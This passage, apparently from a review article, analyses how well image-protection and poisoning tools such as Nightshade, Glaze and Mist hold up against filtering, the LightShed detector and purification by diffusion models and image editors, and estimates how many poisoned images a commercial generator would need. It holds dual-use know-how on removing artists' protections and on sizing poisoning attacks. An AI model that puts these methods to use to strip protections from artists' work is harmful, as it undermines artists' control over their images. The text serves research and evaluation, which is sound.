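| High training loss | Nightshade | 73% | 47% | Attack success falls by less than 5% |
| Caption that doesn't match the picture | Mismatched captions | 91% | 89% | Not reported |
| Caption that doesn't match the picture | Nightshade | 63% | 47% | Attack success falls by less than 4% |
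| Unusual gradient | Nightshade | Not reported | Under 32% | Not reported |

Nightshade samples are designed to cause large training errors, so the first filter measured each image's loss on a clean model and removed those with the highest loss. It missed an average of 159 out of 300 poison samples, more than enough for a successful attack, because web data contains many strange images and bad captions that also cause high loss. Shan and colleagues add that unusual clean images help a model handle rare cases, so removing them would probably do harm.

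The result depends partly on the choice of 300 samples. If protectors placed only 50 poisoned samples of a concept, the same filter would leave about 26, fewer than the 50 with which Nightshade reached 70% to 80% success. A mediocre filter may therefore help when a concept has few poisoned samples.

The caption filter worked well on plain mislabelling but badly on Nightshade. Shan and colleagues argue that a generator's encoder keeps fine detail, including the perturbation, because it has to reconstruct the picture, while an alignment model such as CLIP relies on broader features because it only has to match pictures with descriptions. Judged by those broader features, a poisoned picture of a dog still matches the caption "dog". Recaptioning failed for the same reason. When the researchers had a captioning model called BLIP rewrite every caption, it often named the poisoned concept or a related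 one, and attack success fell by less than 6%. They concede that a trainer might build an alignment model that responds to the perturbations, but they left that for later work.

The gradient filter computed how each picture would change the model's weights and flagged the outliers. It caught fewer than a third of the poisoned pictures when they made up 1% of the dataset.

A trainer can also count how often each concept appears and look for sudden jumps, but these counts vary even without poisoning. When Shan and colleagues drew pairs of random samples from LAION-5B, each with 500,000 image-text pairs, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two samples. For the model trained from scratch, 300 poison samples changed the frequency of most targeted concepts by less than 30%. Each concept had 2,260 related clean images on average, so 300 more is an increase of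 13%. Poison would be harder to hide in the smaller updates that Shan and colleagues used for SDXL. There, 100 poison samples would roughly double the number of captions that mention "dog", and a trainer who knew the word's usual frequency would almost certainly notice.

The precision figures in the table overstate how well these filters would work in use. Precision depends on how common the poison is, and these figures are possible only if poison made up between a quarter and a half of the test pictures. With 300 poison samples among 100,000 clean pictures, the loss filter would flag 141 poison samples and 10,000 clean pictures, a precision of 1.4%.

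### LightShed: learning the perturbation itself

All of these filters look for side effects of the poison. None uses the trainer's greatest advantage, that anyone can download the tool. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that does.

A trainer can run Nightshade on ordinary pictures to get a clean and a protected version of each. Subtracting one from the other gives the exact perturbation. At the 94 seconds per picture that Shan and colleagues measured, making 10,000 pairs would take one graphics card about 11 days. LightShed then trains an autoencoder on such pairs. An ordinary autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, but this one learns to reproduce only the perturbation, so its output for a clean picture should be close to blank.

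Detection comes down to asking whether the output is blank. LightShed measures this by Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

Here p_k is the share of the output's pixels that have the value k. H is zero if all the pixels are the same, and it rises as their values become more varied. LightShed flags a picture when H exceeds about 0.07. This threshold is very low, because if the logarithm is to base 2, as is usual, an output in which one pixel in a hundred differs from a uniform background scores 0.08. LightShed cleans a flagged picture by subtracting the output from it.

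Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. The loss filter left 159 of 300 poison samples in the training set. A filter with LightShed's recall would usually leave none of the 300, and protectors would have to publish about 250,000 poisoned pictures of one concept for 50 to get through. The team also reports success against Glaze and other tools, and found that a single trained model can recognise perturbations from different tools. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, LightShed still reconstructs the perturbations well when the pictures have been moderately processed, which matters because websites routinely resize and compress uploads.

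### Glaze, unfamiliar patterns and faint changes

A later experiment by Martin, Chan and Ma, described in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, gives a better idea of LightShed's limits. They took six kinds of noise, including perturbations derived from Glaze and Nightshade, faded each one in and out with six masks at eight strengths, and laid the results over the same clean picture. This gave 288 test images, 48 for each kind of noise. They used LightShed as its developers had trained it, with the original threshold.

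| Noise laid over the picture | Average entropy of LightShed's output | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nightshade, then Glaze | 2.460 | 100% |
| Nightshade | 1.271 | 93.8% |
| Random noise, fine-grained | 2.418 | 77.1% |
| Glaze | 0.908 | 50.0% |
| Random noise, enlarged twofold | 0.164 | 41.7% |
| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0.002 | 0% |

The 50% for Glaze does not estimate the share of Glaze-protected artworks that LightShed would catch, because the masks had weakened the perturbation, in some cases to almost nothing, and every test used the same underlying picture. The comparison between rows is more informative, and shows that Glaze leaves a weaker trace than Nightshade under the same conditions, perhaps partly because the published method allows Glaze a smaller visible change.

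LightShed detects stronger noise more often. Across all six kinds of noise, it flagged 30.6% of the images at the weakest setting, 50.0% at the next and 72.2% in the middle of the range. An artist could lower the chance of detection by choosing a very low setting, but would lose most of the protection. In tests by Park and colleagues, the smallest perturbation budget gave almost no protection against imitation.

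The rows for random noise show how LightShed handles patterns it has not learned. It missed the coarsest noise every time, so a future tool that made broad, smooth changes might get past the current version, at least until someone retrained it on pairs from that tool. It also flagged most of the fine-grained noise, even though such noise does not protect images. Film grain and the speckle from a cheap scanner look rather similar to that noise, so the 100% true-negative rate may not hold for every kind of photograph on the web.

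### Why a faint perturbation can be easy to detect

A network can add up changes too slight for people to notice if the changes follow a rule it can learn, as with the noise in unlearnable data. Foerster, who led the work on LightShed, says in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* that the perturbation looks different in each image but "it's still the same process that is applied".

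*Interpreting Structured Perturbations* looked for this regularity in illustrations and 3D renderings treated with Glaze, Nightshade or both. Its most useful evidence comes from Fourier analysis, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine texture, each running in some direction. For example, a drawing with many diagonal edges has strong waves running across those edges. Both tools mainly strengthened waves in directions where the picture's waves were already strong. Glaze strengthened slow and fine waves fairly evenly, while Nightshade added more to the slow waves and had a sharper peak among the fine ones.

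The perturbation follows the picture's own edges and shading, so viewers take it for part of the texture. This also makes it predictable from the picture, and a network can learn to predict it given enough matched pairs of clean and protected images. LightShed's response to protected pictures was strongest in its second and third layers, which deal with texture more than with whole objects, and had nearly vanished by the fifth.

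The study's maps of where the perturbation sits in a picture are weaker evidence. To make them, the researchers blacked out one patch of the clean version at a time and measured the average difference between the result and the protected version. Most of that difference comes from the blacked-out patch itself, so the maps largely record how bright each patch was. For a smoothly shaded cube, the maps for Glaze, Nightshade and both together were almost identical, and the researchers acknowledge that the cube's lighting dominated them.

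Images treated with both tools are easier to detect because the second perturbation does not hide the first. Both perturbations follow the same directions in the picture, and the spectra show more added energy after both than after either alone. LightShed therefore has a stronger signal to reconstruct. It flagged all 48 images with the combined noise in an experiment that applied the tools in the order their developers recommend.

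Making a perturbation less regular does not necessarily hide it from a detector. Martin and colleagues tested LightShed on a pattern whose settings varied randomly between pictures and colour channels, with fine noise in busy areas and coarser noise in flat ones. The team used the pattern only to test the detector and did not claim that it would protect images. LightShed detected it more often than Glaze and less often than Nightshade. LightShed's developers told Fast Company Middle East that a perturbation would have to be far more random to defeat their method, which might make the picture unrecognisable.

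### What false alarms cost in a billion pictures

Suppose a dataset contains one billion pictures, of which one million carry Nightshade's perturbation. The one million figure is hypothetical, because nobody knows how many protected pictures are online, and it is probably too high. The table compares the loss filter with a detector that has LightShed's recall, at several false-positive rates.

| Filter | Protected pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged | Share of flagged pictures that are protected |
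|---|---|---|---|
| High loss, 10% false positives | 470,000 | 99.9 million | 0.5% |
| LightShed's recall, 1% false positives | 999,800 | 10 million | 9% |
| LightShed's recall, 0.01% false positives | 999,800 | 99,900 | 91% |
| LightShed's recall, no false positives | 999,800 | 0 | 100% |

No test can establish the last row for certain. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on 10,000 clean pictures, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 false alarms per billion clean pictures.

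Even so, a large trainer can tolerate losses of this size. MONET's pipeline kept only about one pair in 28, so losing another 1% is trivial by comparison, and losing 10% would be unwelcome but bearable. It would be more serious if the false alarms fell mostly on one kind of picture, such as grainy photographs, and left the model worse at producing it.

Shan and colleagues also point out that any detector has to work on millions or billions of samples. Computing time is unlikely to prevent detection at that scale. If a detector like LightShed took a hundredth of a second per picture, a billion pictures would take about 2,800 hours on one graphics card. Shan and colleagues cite a figure of 150,000 graphics-card hours for training the first version of Stable Diffusion. Trainers also already run every picture through several scoring and captioning models.

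### Whether detection is a success for the owner

Shan and colleagues reply that a detected Nightshade picture still acts as a "do-not-train" filter. This is true if the trainer discards the pictures the detector flags. At LightShed's detection rate, such a trainer would exclude nearly every picture treated with Nightshade, including those whose owners' robots.txt files it had ignored. But an older, unprotected copy of a treated picture would pass the filter.

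The argument fails if the trainer cleans the pictures instead of discarding them. LightShed has already estimated the perturbation by the time it flags a picture, so the trainer only has to subtract it. The trainer's only reason to avoid a protected picture is that the perturbation would damage the model, and the subtraction is meant to remove that danger. If detection were enough to protect a picture, a line of text in the image file saying "do not train" would work better than a hidden perturbation, but a company that ignores robots.txt would probably ignore that line too.

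A false alarm also does less harm if the trainer cleans flagged pictures instead of discarding them. Subtracting a faint, mistaken estimate of the perturbation leaves an unprotected picture almost unchanged, whereas discarding the picture loses it entirely.

Whether a trainer discards protected pictures or cleans them probably depends on how much it wants those particular pictures. In the billion-picture example, only 0.1% are protected, and a company could drop them all with negligible loss. A firm assembling a small collection of first-rate illustration has more reason to clean them. Someone who wants to imitate one artist has no substitute for that artist's work and gains nothing by discarding it. The "do-not-train" argument is therefore reasonable for Nightshade, whose main target is the large base model, but it is almost no use to an artist who relies on Glaze.

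LightShed cleans a picture by subtracting its estimate of the perturbation, so the cleaning can only be as accurate as that estimate. Accuracy may also differ between protection tools. LightShed did poorly on Mist in a later user study in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026). The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, described LightShed as restoring a picture to its original form, which is too strong.

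## Removing the perturbation with image-restoration models

LightShed has to learn a tool's pattern from matched pictures before it can subtract that pattern. Image-restoration models can remove perturbations without this preparation. They have learned from huge numbers of ordinary pictures what edges, faces and skies usually look like, and they redraw a damaged picture to match. Researchers call this process purification when the damage is an adversarial perturbation. An imitator needs only a model that anyone can download, not the protection tool or a clean copy of the artwork.

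### Why purifiers add noise first

Weili Nie and others devised DiffPure, the best-known purifier, in 2022 to clean adversarial pictures before a classifier processed them. As Hönig and colleagues describe it, DiffPure starts by mixing the protected picture x_adv with random noise ε:

x_t = √α · x_adv + √(1 − α) · ε

The number α sets the balance between the artwork and the added noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, as it does when generating a picture, but starts from the noisy artwork instead of pure noise. Nie and others proved that this tends to weaken adversarial perturbations under certain idealised conditions.

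Adding noise alone does little to counter the perturbation, because the noise largely cancels out when a network adds up a faint pattern over the whole picture. In *IMPRESS*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) added noise to paintings protected with a version of Glaze and then fine-tuned a generator on them. A classifier recognised the artist's genre in 41% of the imitations, compared with 43% when they added no noise.

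What the noise does is weaken the evidence for each faint detail, so that the restoration model relies more on what it has learned from clean pictures. A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose details of some kind typically shift a colour value by s, and the added noise typically shifts it by n. The estimate with the smallest average squared error then keeps only part of what it finds:

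share kept = s² / (s² + n²)

With noise of 20 on the scale from 0 to 255, an edge with a contrast of 60 keeps 90% of its strength, while a detail with a contrast of 8, a common perturbation budget, keeps 14%. A diffusion model does much more than this formula describes, because it recognises whole shapes and draws new fine detail to replace what it discards.

The formula treats a perturbation the same as real texture of equal strength, so faint brushwork and paper grain disappear too, and the model replaces them with an estimate. Noise hides broad patterns less well than fine ones, because averaging over neighbouring pixels cancels the noise but leaves a pattern that stretches across them.

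*BlurGuard* (2025), which presents a protection against AI editing, describes a later purifier that cuts a large picture into overlapping tiles, purifies each tile and merges them. Another, PDM-Pure, uses diffusion models that work directly on pixels. This should help against Glaze and Mist, because their perturbations are computed to mislead an encoder, which pixel-based models don't have. *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited* (2024) reports that, for every protection tested, Stable Diffusion could learn effectively from purified pictures.

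### IMPRESS and the dispute over its results

Cao and colleagues found a way to use the protection's own effect against it. An autoencoder should return an ordinary picture almost unchanged. If a perturbation makes the encoder represent a Monet as something closer to cubism, the decoder returns a picture that has drifted towards cubism, and the output no longer matches the input. IMPRESS searches for a picture without this mismatch that still looks like the protected one:

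minimise over x: ‖x − 𝓓(𝓔(x))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x_adv) − p, 0)

Here 𝓔 is the encoder and 𝓓 is the decoder. The first term measures the mismatch, and the second is a soft limit on visible change, like the one in Glaze.

Researchers tested the purification method by fine-tuning a generator on 24 works per artist from WikiArt and checking whether CLIP ranked the artist's genre among its top three out of 39. It did so for 90.8% of imitations from clean pictures, 42.5% from protected ones and 87.0% from purified ones. A second classifier gave 95.4%, 42.9% and 82.3%. With that classifier, the figure was about 68% after either JPEG compression or resizing, so even these simple treatments undid roughly half of the protection.

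The starting figure of 42.5% is suspiciously high, because in Glaze's original tests CLIP's top three genres included the right one for only about 4% of imitations. Cao and colleagues had rebuilt Glaze from its published description, and their version was apparently much weaker than the original.

Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, raised other objections after running the IMPRESS code. Cao and colleagues had concentrated on famous painters such as Monet, whose styles Stable Diffusion could already imitate. When the Glaze team tested IMPRESS on work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the resulting imitations contained obvious artefacts. So did imitations of Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, two historical painters whose works have smooth surfaces, perhaps because IMPRESS has to add a further perturbation that exactly restores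 the smoothness. IMPRESS also blurred unperturbed pictures.

The Glaze team also rejected the CLIP measure, because a very bad cubist painting would still be classified as cubism. The team had used the same measure for its own automatic check, and says it stopped in October 2023. Its evidence against IMPRESS is a set of sample pictures, without scores or a panel of raters, so it shows that IMPRESS can fail but not how often.

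### Noisy upscaling against Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth

Hönig and colleagues answered most of these objections with a larger test that relied on human judgement. They chose ten artists with varied styles, five of them living artists from the portfolio site ArtStation and five historical, including Albrecht Dürer and Edward Hopper. They protected 18 pictures by each artist with Glaze 1.1.1 at its highest setting, with Mist or with Anti-DreamBooth, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 using a standard public script.

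Hönig and colleagues tried four countermeasures: added noise, DiffPure, an extended version of IMPRESS called IMPRESS++, and a new method called noisy upscaling. An upscaler enlarges a picture and fills in missing detail. Glaze's developers had already tested one on pictures they first compressed as JPEGs, and found that Glaze's protection survived. Hönig and colleagues discovered that the upscaler magnified the compression marks. However, it was trained on noisy pictures and repairs noise well, so they replaced the compression with noise, which made the method far more effective.

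For each artist and method, they generated pictures of ten subjects, such as a mountain or a piano. Five crowd workers compared each picture with one of the same subject from a model fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected work, choosing which had the higher quality and which better fitted the artist's style. The score is the share of votes for the picture made from protected work. A score of 50% means the protection makes no difference, and 0% means it spoils every imitation. The table gives the average scores for quality and style.

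| Treatment of the protected pictures | Anti-DreamBooth (quality / style) | Glaze 1.1.1 (quality / style) | Mist (quality / style) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% / 22% | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% |
| Added noise | 21% / 31% | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% |
| DiffPure | 27% / 31% | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% |
| IMPRESS++ | 32% / 29% | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% |
| Noisy upscaling | 45% / 44% | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% |
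| Best of the four for each picture | 57% / 52% | 57% / 51% | 62% / 53% |

Noisy upscaling worked best, with a median score across artists above 40% for every tool. It treats the pictures before training and needs no access to the generator's weights, so an imitator could also use it with a commercial fine-tuning service. It took 217 seconds per picture on a workstation graphics card, or a little over an hour for a set of 18.

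The last row compares the most successful of four attempts, as judged by the raters, with a single attempt from unprotected work. The best of four would win more than half the time even if each attempt were only as good as the baseline, so scores above 50% don't mean that protection improves imitations. However, a real imitator could also make several attempts and keep the best.

Glaze was weak even when imitators used no countermeasure. Hönig and colleagues measured its score after ordinary fine-tuning at about 30%, close to the style figure in the table. They calculate that the success rates in the original Glaze study would imply 10% at most. The difference probably comes from the fine-tuning script. The one Glaze's developers shared with them used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1, and it produced worse imitations even from unprotected art. Artists can't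 control which script an imitator uses, so a protection that depends on the script is fragile.

### Differences between artists

The scores behind these averages differ widely. The next table gives the mean of each artist's quality and style scores. A1 to A5 are the living artists who stayed anonymous.

| Artist | Glaze, no removal | Glaze, noisy upscaling | Mist, noisy upscaling | Anti-DreamBooth, noisy upscaling |
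|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 8% | 21% | 17% | 30% |
| A2 | 24% | 44% | 56% | 49% |
| A3 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 41% |
| A4 | 39% | 56% | 57% | 54% |
| A5 | 15% | 36% | 54% | 57% |
| Albrecht Dürer | 12% | 32% | 44% | 43% |
| Alphonse Mucha | 44% | 54% | 51% | 54% |
| Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva | 34% | 39% | 36% | 36% |
| Edvard Munch | 39% | 43% | 35% | 46% |
| Edward Hopper | 32% | 47% | 38% | 35% |

Each figure is based on 100 votes, five for each pair of pictures, so differences of ten points may be chance. The gap between A1 and A4 is much too wide to be chance. After noisy upscaling, Glaze still gave A1 a good deal of protection but A4 almost none. A1's style was also hard to imitate from unprotected work. In pairs where all five raters preferred the unprotected version, Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler had usually removed the artefacts, but that neither picture matched the artist's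 style well.

The artists' fame made little difference overall. Noisy upscaling scored 43.5% for the living artists and 42.2% for the historical ones, which is evidence against the objection that purification works only on painters the generator already knows. For Glaze alone, the averages were 38% for living artists and 43% for historical ones. This slight difference is in the direction Glaze's developers would expect, but it is weak evidence because each group had only five artists.

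The raters were crowd workers, not artists. Most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study of the tools' weaknesses, though a few agreed that the imitations of their own work succeeded. After a pilot study produced answers little better than guesses, the researchers required the crowd workers to answer at least 80% of the control questions correctly. These raters may still miss differences that an illustrator would notice. But artists who fear losing customers have reason to care what ordinary buyers think.

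### Texture, flat colour and Glaze 2.1

Hönig and colleagues sent their findings to the toolmakers before publication. Glaze's developers confirmed on their website that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They compare noisy upscaling to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a diffusion model fill in the holes. They argue that removing more of Glaze this way also removes more of the artist's own pixels, which carry the style the imitator wants.

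The researchers expect the loss of image quality to depend on the style. Cartoons and anime are easier to strip of protection because flat colour has little texture to lose and is easy for a model to redraw. Textured paintings, faces and high-contrast pictures deteriorate faster. The same team had found smooth styles the hardest to purify with IMPRESS. This is compatible with their expectation because IMPRESS has to calculate a correction that leaves a smooth surface intact, while an upscaler generates a new one.

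The simplified formula above supports the Glaze team's point about texture, but the measurements are less clear. Hönig and colleagues applied noisy upscaling to unprotected originals, two by each of six artists, and asked raters to compare the results with the originals. The raters preferred the quality of the upscaled picture 50% of the time and its style 48.3% of the time, so on average they noticed almost no loss. Twelve pictures are too few to compare textured and flat styles, and the raters were again not artists. The Glaze team's first tests also exaggerated the damage. The team had used its own version of the upscaler, and later acknowledged that Hönig and colleagues' code produced better pictures.

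In response to the attack, the developers released Glaze 2.1, which added what they called "short term tweaks" against noisy upscaling, and promised a stronger update later. They say it protects better than earlier versions and show examples of detailed photographs, highly textured art and art with smooth or flat colour, but they give no success rates. Hönig and colleagues had already tested Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 on one cartoon-style artist, Stas Voloshin. Both tools added more visible perturbations than their predecessors, but noisy upscaling still allowed a nearly perfect imitation. The test did not include a user study, and it was a hard case for the tools because the Glaze team regards such flat styles as especially vulnerable.

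At least one outside study has tested Glaze 2.1. *Evaluating Glaze's Effectiveness* (Nasyrov, Bach and Laube, 2025) examined it with non-artists, after treatments such as JPEG compression, scaling, blurring and sharpening. These are changes that social media platforms typically make to uploads, and they are much milder than redrawing the picture with a diffusion model.

Both sides agree that Glaze is limited when the base model already knows the style, as with Van Gogh, impressionism or a popular kind of anime. Its developers describe it as "less or not effective" in such cases. Perturbing newly published pictures cannot remove what the model learned earlier.

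### General image editors as purifiers

In February 2026, Pleimling and colleagues showed that an imitator no longer needs a specialised method. They gave protected pictures to general image-to-image models, which alter a picture according to a written instruction, and asked in plain language for a cleaner version. They did not tailor the procedure to any protection tool. They used four open models, the largest being FLUX, and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

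Of the six schemes tested, only Mist tries to spoil imitation. UnGANable hinders face editing, SIREN lets owners trace pictures used in fine-tuning, and the other three are watermarks. The table gives the results with FLUX.

| Scheme | What the figure measures | Before removal | After FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist | Imitations with the right style in CLIP's top three | 1.3% | 74.6% |
| UnGANable | Reconstructed faces that match the person | 0% | 76.1% |
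| SIREN | Training use that the owner can trace | 100% | 1.6% |
| PRC watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 25.8% |
| Tree-Ring watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 79.1% |
| VINE watermark | Watermarks detected | 100% | 87.8% |

The smallest and oldest model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, generally did worse than the newer ones, which suggests that purification will improve as image models do. The models also usually beat DiffPure. Pleimling and colleagues attribute this to the models' use of compressed latents, which discard some of the perturbation. Their version of DiffPure worked on pixels instead, but it also used older models trained on a much narrower range of pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

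For the Mist result, Pleimling and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 protected paintings by Van Gogh. INSIGHT, an earlier specialised attack that uses a photograph of each protected picture as a guide, reached 48.2% on the same measure. The large rise to 74.6% overstates how well the style came back. Even after FLUX, CLIP ranked post-impressionism first for only 4.1% of the imitations. The comparison gives no figure for a model fine-tuned on unprotected paintings, so the highest score that removal could have reached is unknown. The generator had also learned the style of artists like Van Gogh before it was fine-tuned.

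### The comparison with LightShed

Pleimling and colleagues also compared their method with LightShed and noisy upscaling on 100 photographs of cats protected with Mist v3. They made imitations by textual inversion, using five pictures at a time, and raters compared these with imitations made from clean photographs. The next table shows how often raters preferred the imitations from clean photographs, so a lower figure means a more successful imitation.

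| Treatment of the Mist-protected photographs | More detail in the clean version | Clean version fits "cat" better | Clean version more realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 59% | 38% | 44% |
| Noisy upscaling | 93% | 60% | 85% |
| LightShed | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 18% |

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist effectively, but the first row suggests that Mist had barely protected the cats to begin with. Imitations from Mist-protected photographs had more noise than the clean version in every pair, but there was no statistically significant difference in detail, fit or realism. By these measures, LightShed and noisy upscaling left the imitator worse off than no removal at all, presumably because they damaged the photographs, which were only 256 pixels wide.

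GPT-4o has the opposite problem as a test of removal. Training on the photographs it treated produced better cats than training on the untouched originals, so it must have improved the pictures as well as cleaning them. This helps someone who wants realistic cats, but it could be a drawback for someone copying a painter, because the model may also replace the features that make the style recognisable. The cat test did not measure style, so it can't show whether this happens.

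The study was also small. Fifteen people took part in the comparison with clean imitations, and six in a direct comparison of GPT-4o with the two specialised methods. The result for each treatment in the table is based on 20 pairs of images, with three raters per pair.

### Attempts to make perturbations that survive removal

A protector who knows about purification can try to allow for it when computing the perturbation. Cao and colleagues did this for Glaze by adding their own mismatch term, weighted by β, to its objective, so that a protected picture would also pass through the autoencoder unchanged. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the genre, so lower figures are better for the artist.

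| Weight of the new term (β) | Protected pictures | After IMPRESS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 41.0% | 84.6% |
| 40 | 40.8% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 47.1% | 85.7% |
| 1,000 | 77.1% | 82.1% |

No weight on the new term helped much. IMPRESS still removed the protection when the weight was small, and a large weight meant Glaze gave little protection to begin with. The two aims conflict because Glaze works by making the encoder misrepresent the picture, and the new term penalises the mismatch this causes. A more elaborate optimiser designed for competing aims did no better.

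Pleimling and colleagues included the purifier in the optimisation that produces the perturbation. For UnGANable, they ran a restoration model on the picture after each round, so that the next round could adapt to what had survived. They tried this on 17 faces for which removal had previously succeeded every time, and removal still succeeded for 83%. The optimisation stopped improving after about four rounds. The same approach failed completely for SIREN, where purification still reduced the share of detected pictures from 99% to zero. Each experiment tried only one simple design, so the results don't rule out other designs, and neither involved a tool that protects style.

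Developers of other protections do report some success. According to Li and colleagues, MetaCloak extends Anti-DreamBooth by including simple changes to the picture in the optimisation. Their own StyleGuard accounts for purifiers in a similar way, but it did far better in their tests than in the later comparison by Kang and colleagues. Purification can also undo protections against AI editing. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* found that it made protected pictures editable again in two versions of Stable Diffusion.

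Broad, slow changes may be harder to remove than fine ones. VINE places its watermark in a picture's low frequencies, meaning its gradual changes in brightness and colour, and FLUX left 87.8% of the marks detectable. Pleimling and colleagues see promise in this approach but found that VINE concentrates its changes near the picture's edges, so trimming 0.7% of the picture reduced detection to 6.6%. A watermark only needs to remain readable, whereas a style protection would have to mislead a generator, and a gradual change strong enough to do that might be visible.

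### Which tests included Nightshade

Most of the evidence on purification concerns Glaze and Mist, often in old versions.

| Test | Protection tools | Nightshade included |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | A rebuilt Glaze, PhotoGuard | No |
| Hönig and colleagues | Glaze 1.1.1, Mist, Anti-DreamBooth, with a brief check of Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2 | No |
| Nasyrov and colleagues | Glaze 2.1 | No |
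| Foerster and colleagues | Nightshade, Glaze and others | Yes |
| Pleimling and colleagues | Mist and five schemes with other purposes | No |

Only the LightShed study by Foerster and colleagues tested removal on Nightshade, and LightShed subtracts a learned pattern instead of redrawing the picture. Noisy upscaling and general image editors would probably weaken Nightshade too, since it computes its perturbation much as Glaze does, with a similar limit on visible change. But some of the poison might survive, because in the Fourier analysis of both tools, Nightshade added more to a picture's low frequencies (gradual variation) than to its high frequencies (fine detail), and noise hides low frequencies less well. How much would survive still needs to be tested.

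Processing time also matters more for Nightshade, because its target is a company with an enormous dataset. At 217 seconds per picture, noisy upscaling would take about 60 million graphics-card hours for a billion pictures, about 400 times the number that Nightshade's developers cite for training the first Stable Diffusion. For a million pictures already flagged by a detector, it would take about 60,000 hours. A company could afford that, but discarding the pictures would be cheaper.

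## Whether poisoned images would damage a commercial image generator

Nightshade's best results come from a model trained on one million image-caption pairs and from existing models trained further on 100,000. A commercial generator is trained on hundreds of times as many images, which its makers filter and recaption first. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiment at that scale, so any estimate of the danger has to combine calculation with smaller tests of individual stages, such as filtering and recaptioning.

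### Scaling up the 2% ratio

In the model trained from scratch, Nightshade needed about 2% as many poisoned images as there were clean images related to the targeted concept. The table applies this ratio to larger datasets. Only the first row reflects an experiment, and the rest are extrapolated from it.

| Dataset and concept | Clean pictures of the concept | Poison needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million pairs, average tested concept | 2,260 | 45 |
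| 600 million pairs, a concept in one pair per million | 600 | 12 |
| 600 million pairs, a concept in 0.1% of pairs | 600,000 | 12,000 |
| 600 million pairs, "portrait" (3.28% with related words) | 19.7 million | 390,000 |
| 1.2 billion pairs, a concept in 0.1% of pairs | 1.2 million | 24,000 |

If each illustrator had five pictures of dogs, 2,400 illustrators could supply 12,000. Given how many artists downloaded Glaze, finding enough people may be easier than getting them all to poison their pictures towards the same wrong subject.

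If filters discard poisoned and clean pictures at the same rate, the ratio between them doesn't change, but protectors have to publish more poisoned pictures than the table shows. MONET's pipeline kept 103.8 million pairs, about one in 28. For a concept in 0.1% of those pairs, about 2,100 poisoned pictures would have to remain after filtering, so the original scrape would have to include about 58,000.

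Rare concepts would take far fewer images to poison. At a poisoning rate of 2%, a dozen would be enough for an obscure mythical creature or a little-known artist's name, and one person could make them in an afternoon.

All these figures are probably too low. Shan and colleagues measured the ratio using a perturbation computed on the model they were attacking and captions they chose themselves. Going from 45 samples to 12,000 also assumes that the ratio stays the same when the number of samples grows about 270-fold, and it may not.

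*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) offers some evidence that a tiny share of poisoned data can affect a model even when the training set is very large. The researchers altered 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. But making a model misclassify one picture is a far narrower goal than changing what a generator draws whenever someone asks for a dog.

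Updates to a finished model look easier to poison. In the tests with 100,000 pairs, only about 100 clean captions would have mentioned "dog", roughly equal to the 100 Nightshade samples. In an update of 10 million pairs, 100 samples would also be enough if the effect depends on their number, but protectors would need 10,000 if it depends on the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. The larger figure is more likely, because the number required rose with the amount of clean data in the model trained from scratch.

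Ruining the whole model takes many more poisoned images than damaging one concept. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each requires 25,000 images, which is a fifth of the combined data when the update has 100,000 clean image-text pairs. Reaching the same share of an update with 10 million clean pairs would require 2.5 million poisoned images. Damage to one concept is therefore plausible and a general collapse very unlikely, but these figures can't show whether either would happen in a particular company's model.

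Evidence from other attacks doesn't show whether poisoned images would damage a commercial image generator because, according to Duan and colleagues, current poisoning attacks on image generators are mostly limited to the fine-tuning stage.

### Resizing, duplicates and quality filters

The trainer shrinks a poisoned picture to the size the model uses before it reaches the encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works at 512 pixels a side and the newer FLUX at 1,024. If a picture is 2,048 pixels wide, each new pixel averages sixteen old ones for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four for FLUX. Noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel would fall to a quarter of its strength for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and half for FLUX. Nightshade's perturbation should lose less, since much of it changes gradually across the picture and averaging preserves gradual changes. The move to higher resolutions also helps the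 protector a little.

Recompression similarly removes fine detail. LightShed can still reconstruct the perturbation after moderate processing, so ordinary handling evidently doesn't erase it. But a pattern that a detector can recognise may be too weak to mislead a generator.

Removing near-duplicates stops people from adding more poison to the training data by posting one poisoned picture in many places. If the clean original is already online, the pipeline will probably treat it and the poisoned version as copies, because they look almost identical, and keep only one, which may be the original.

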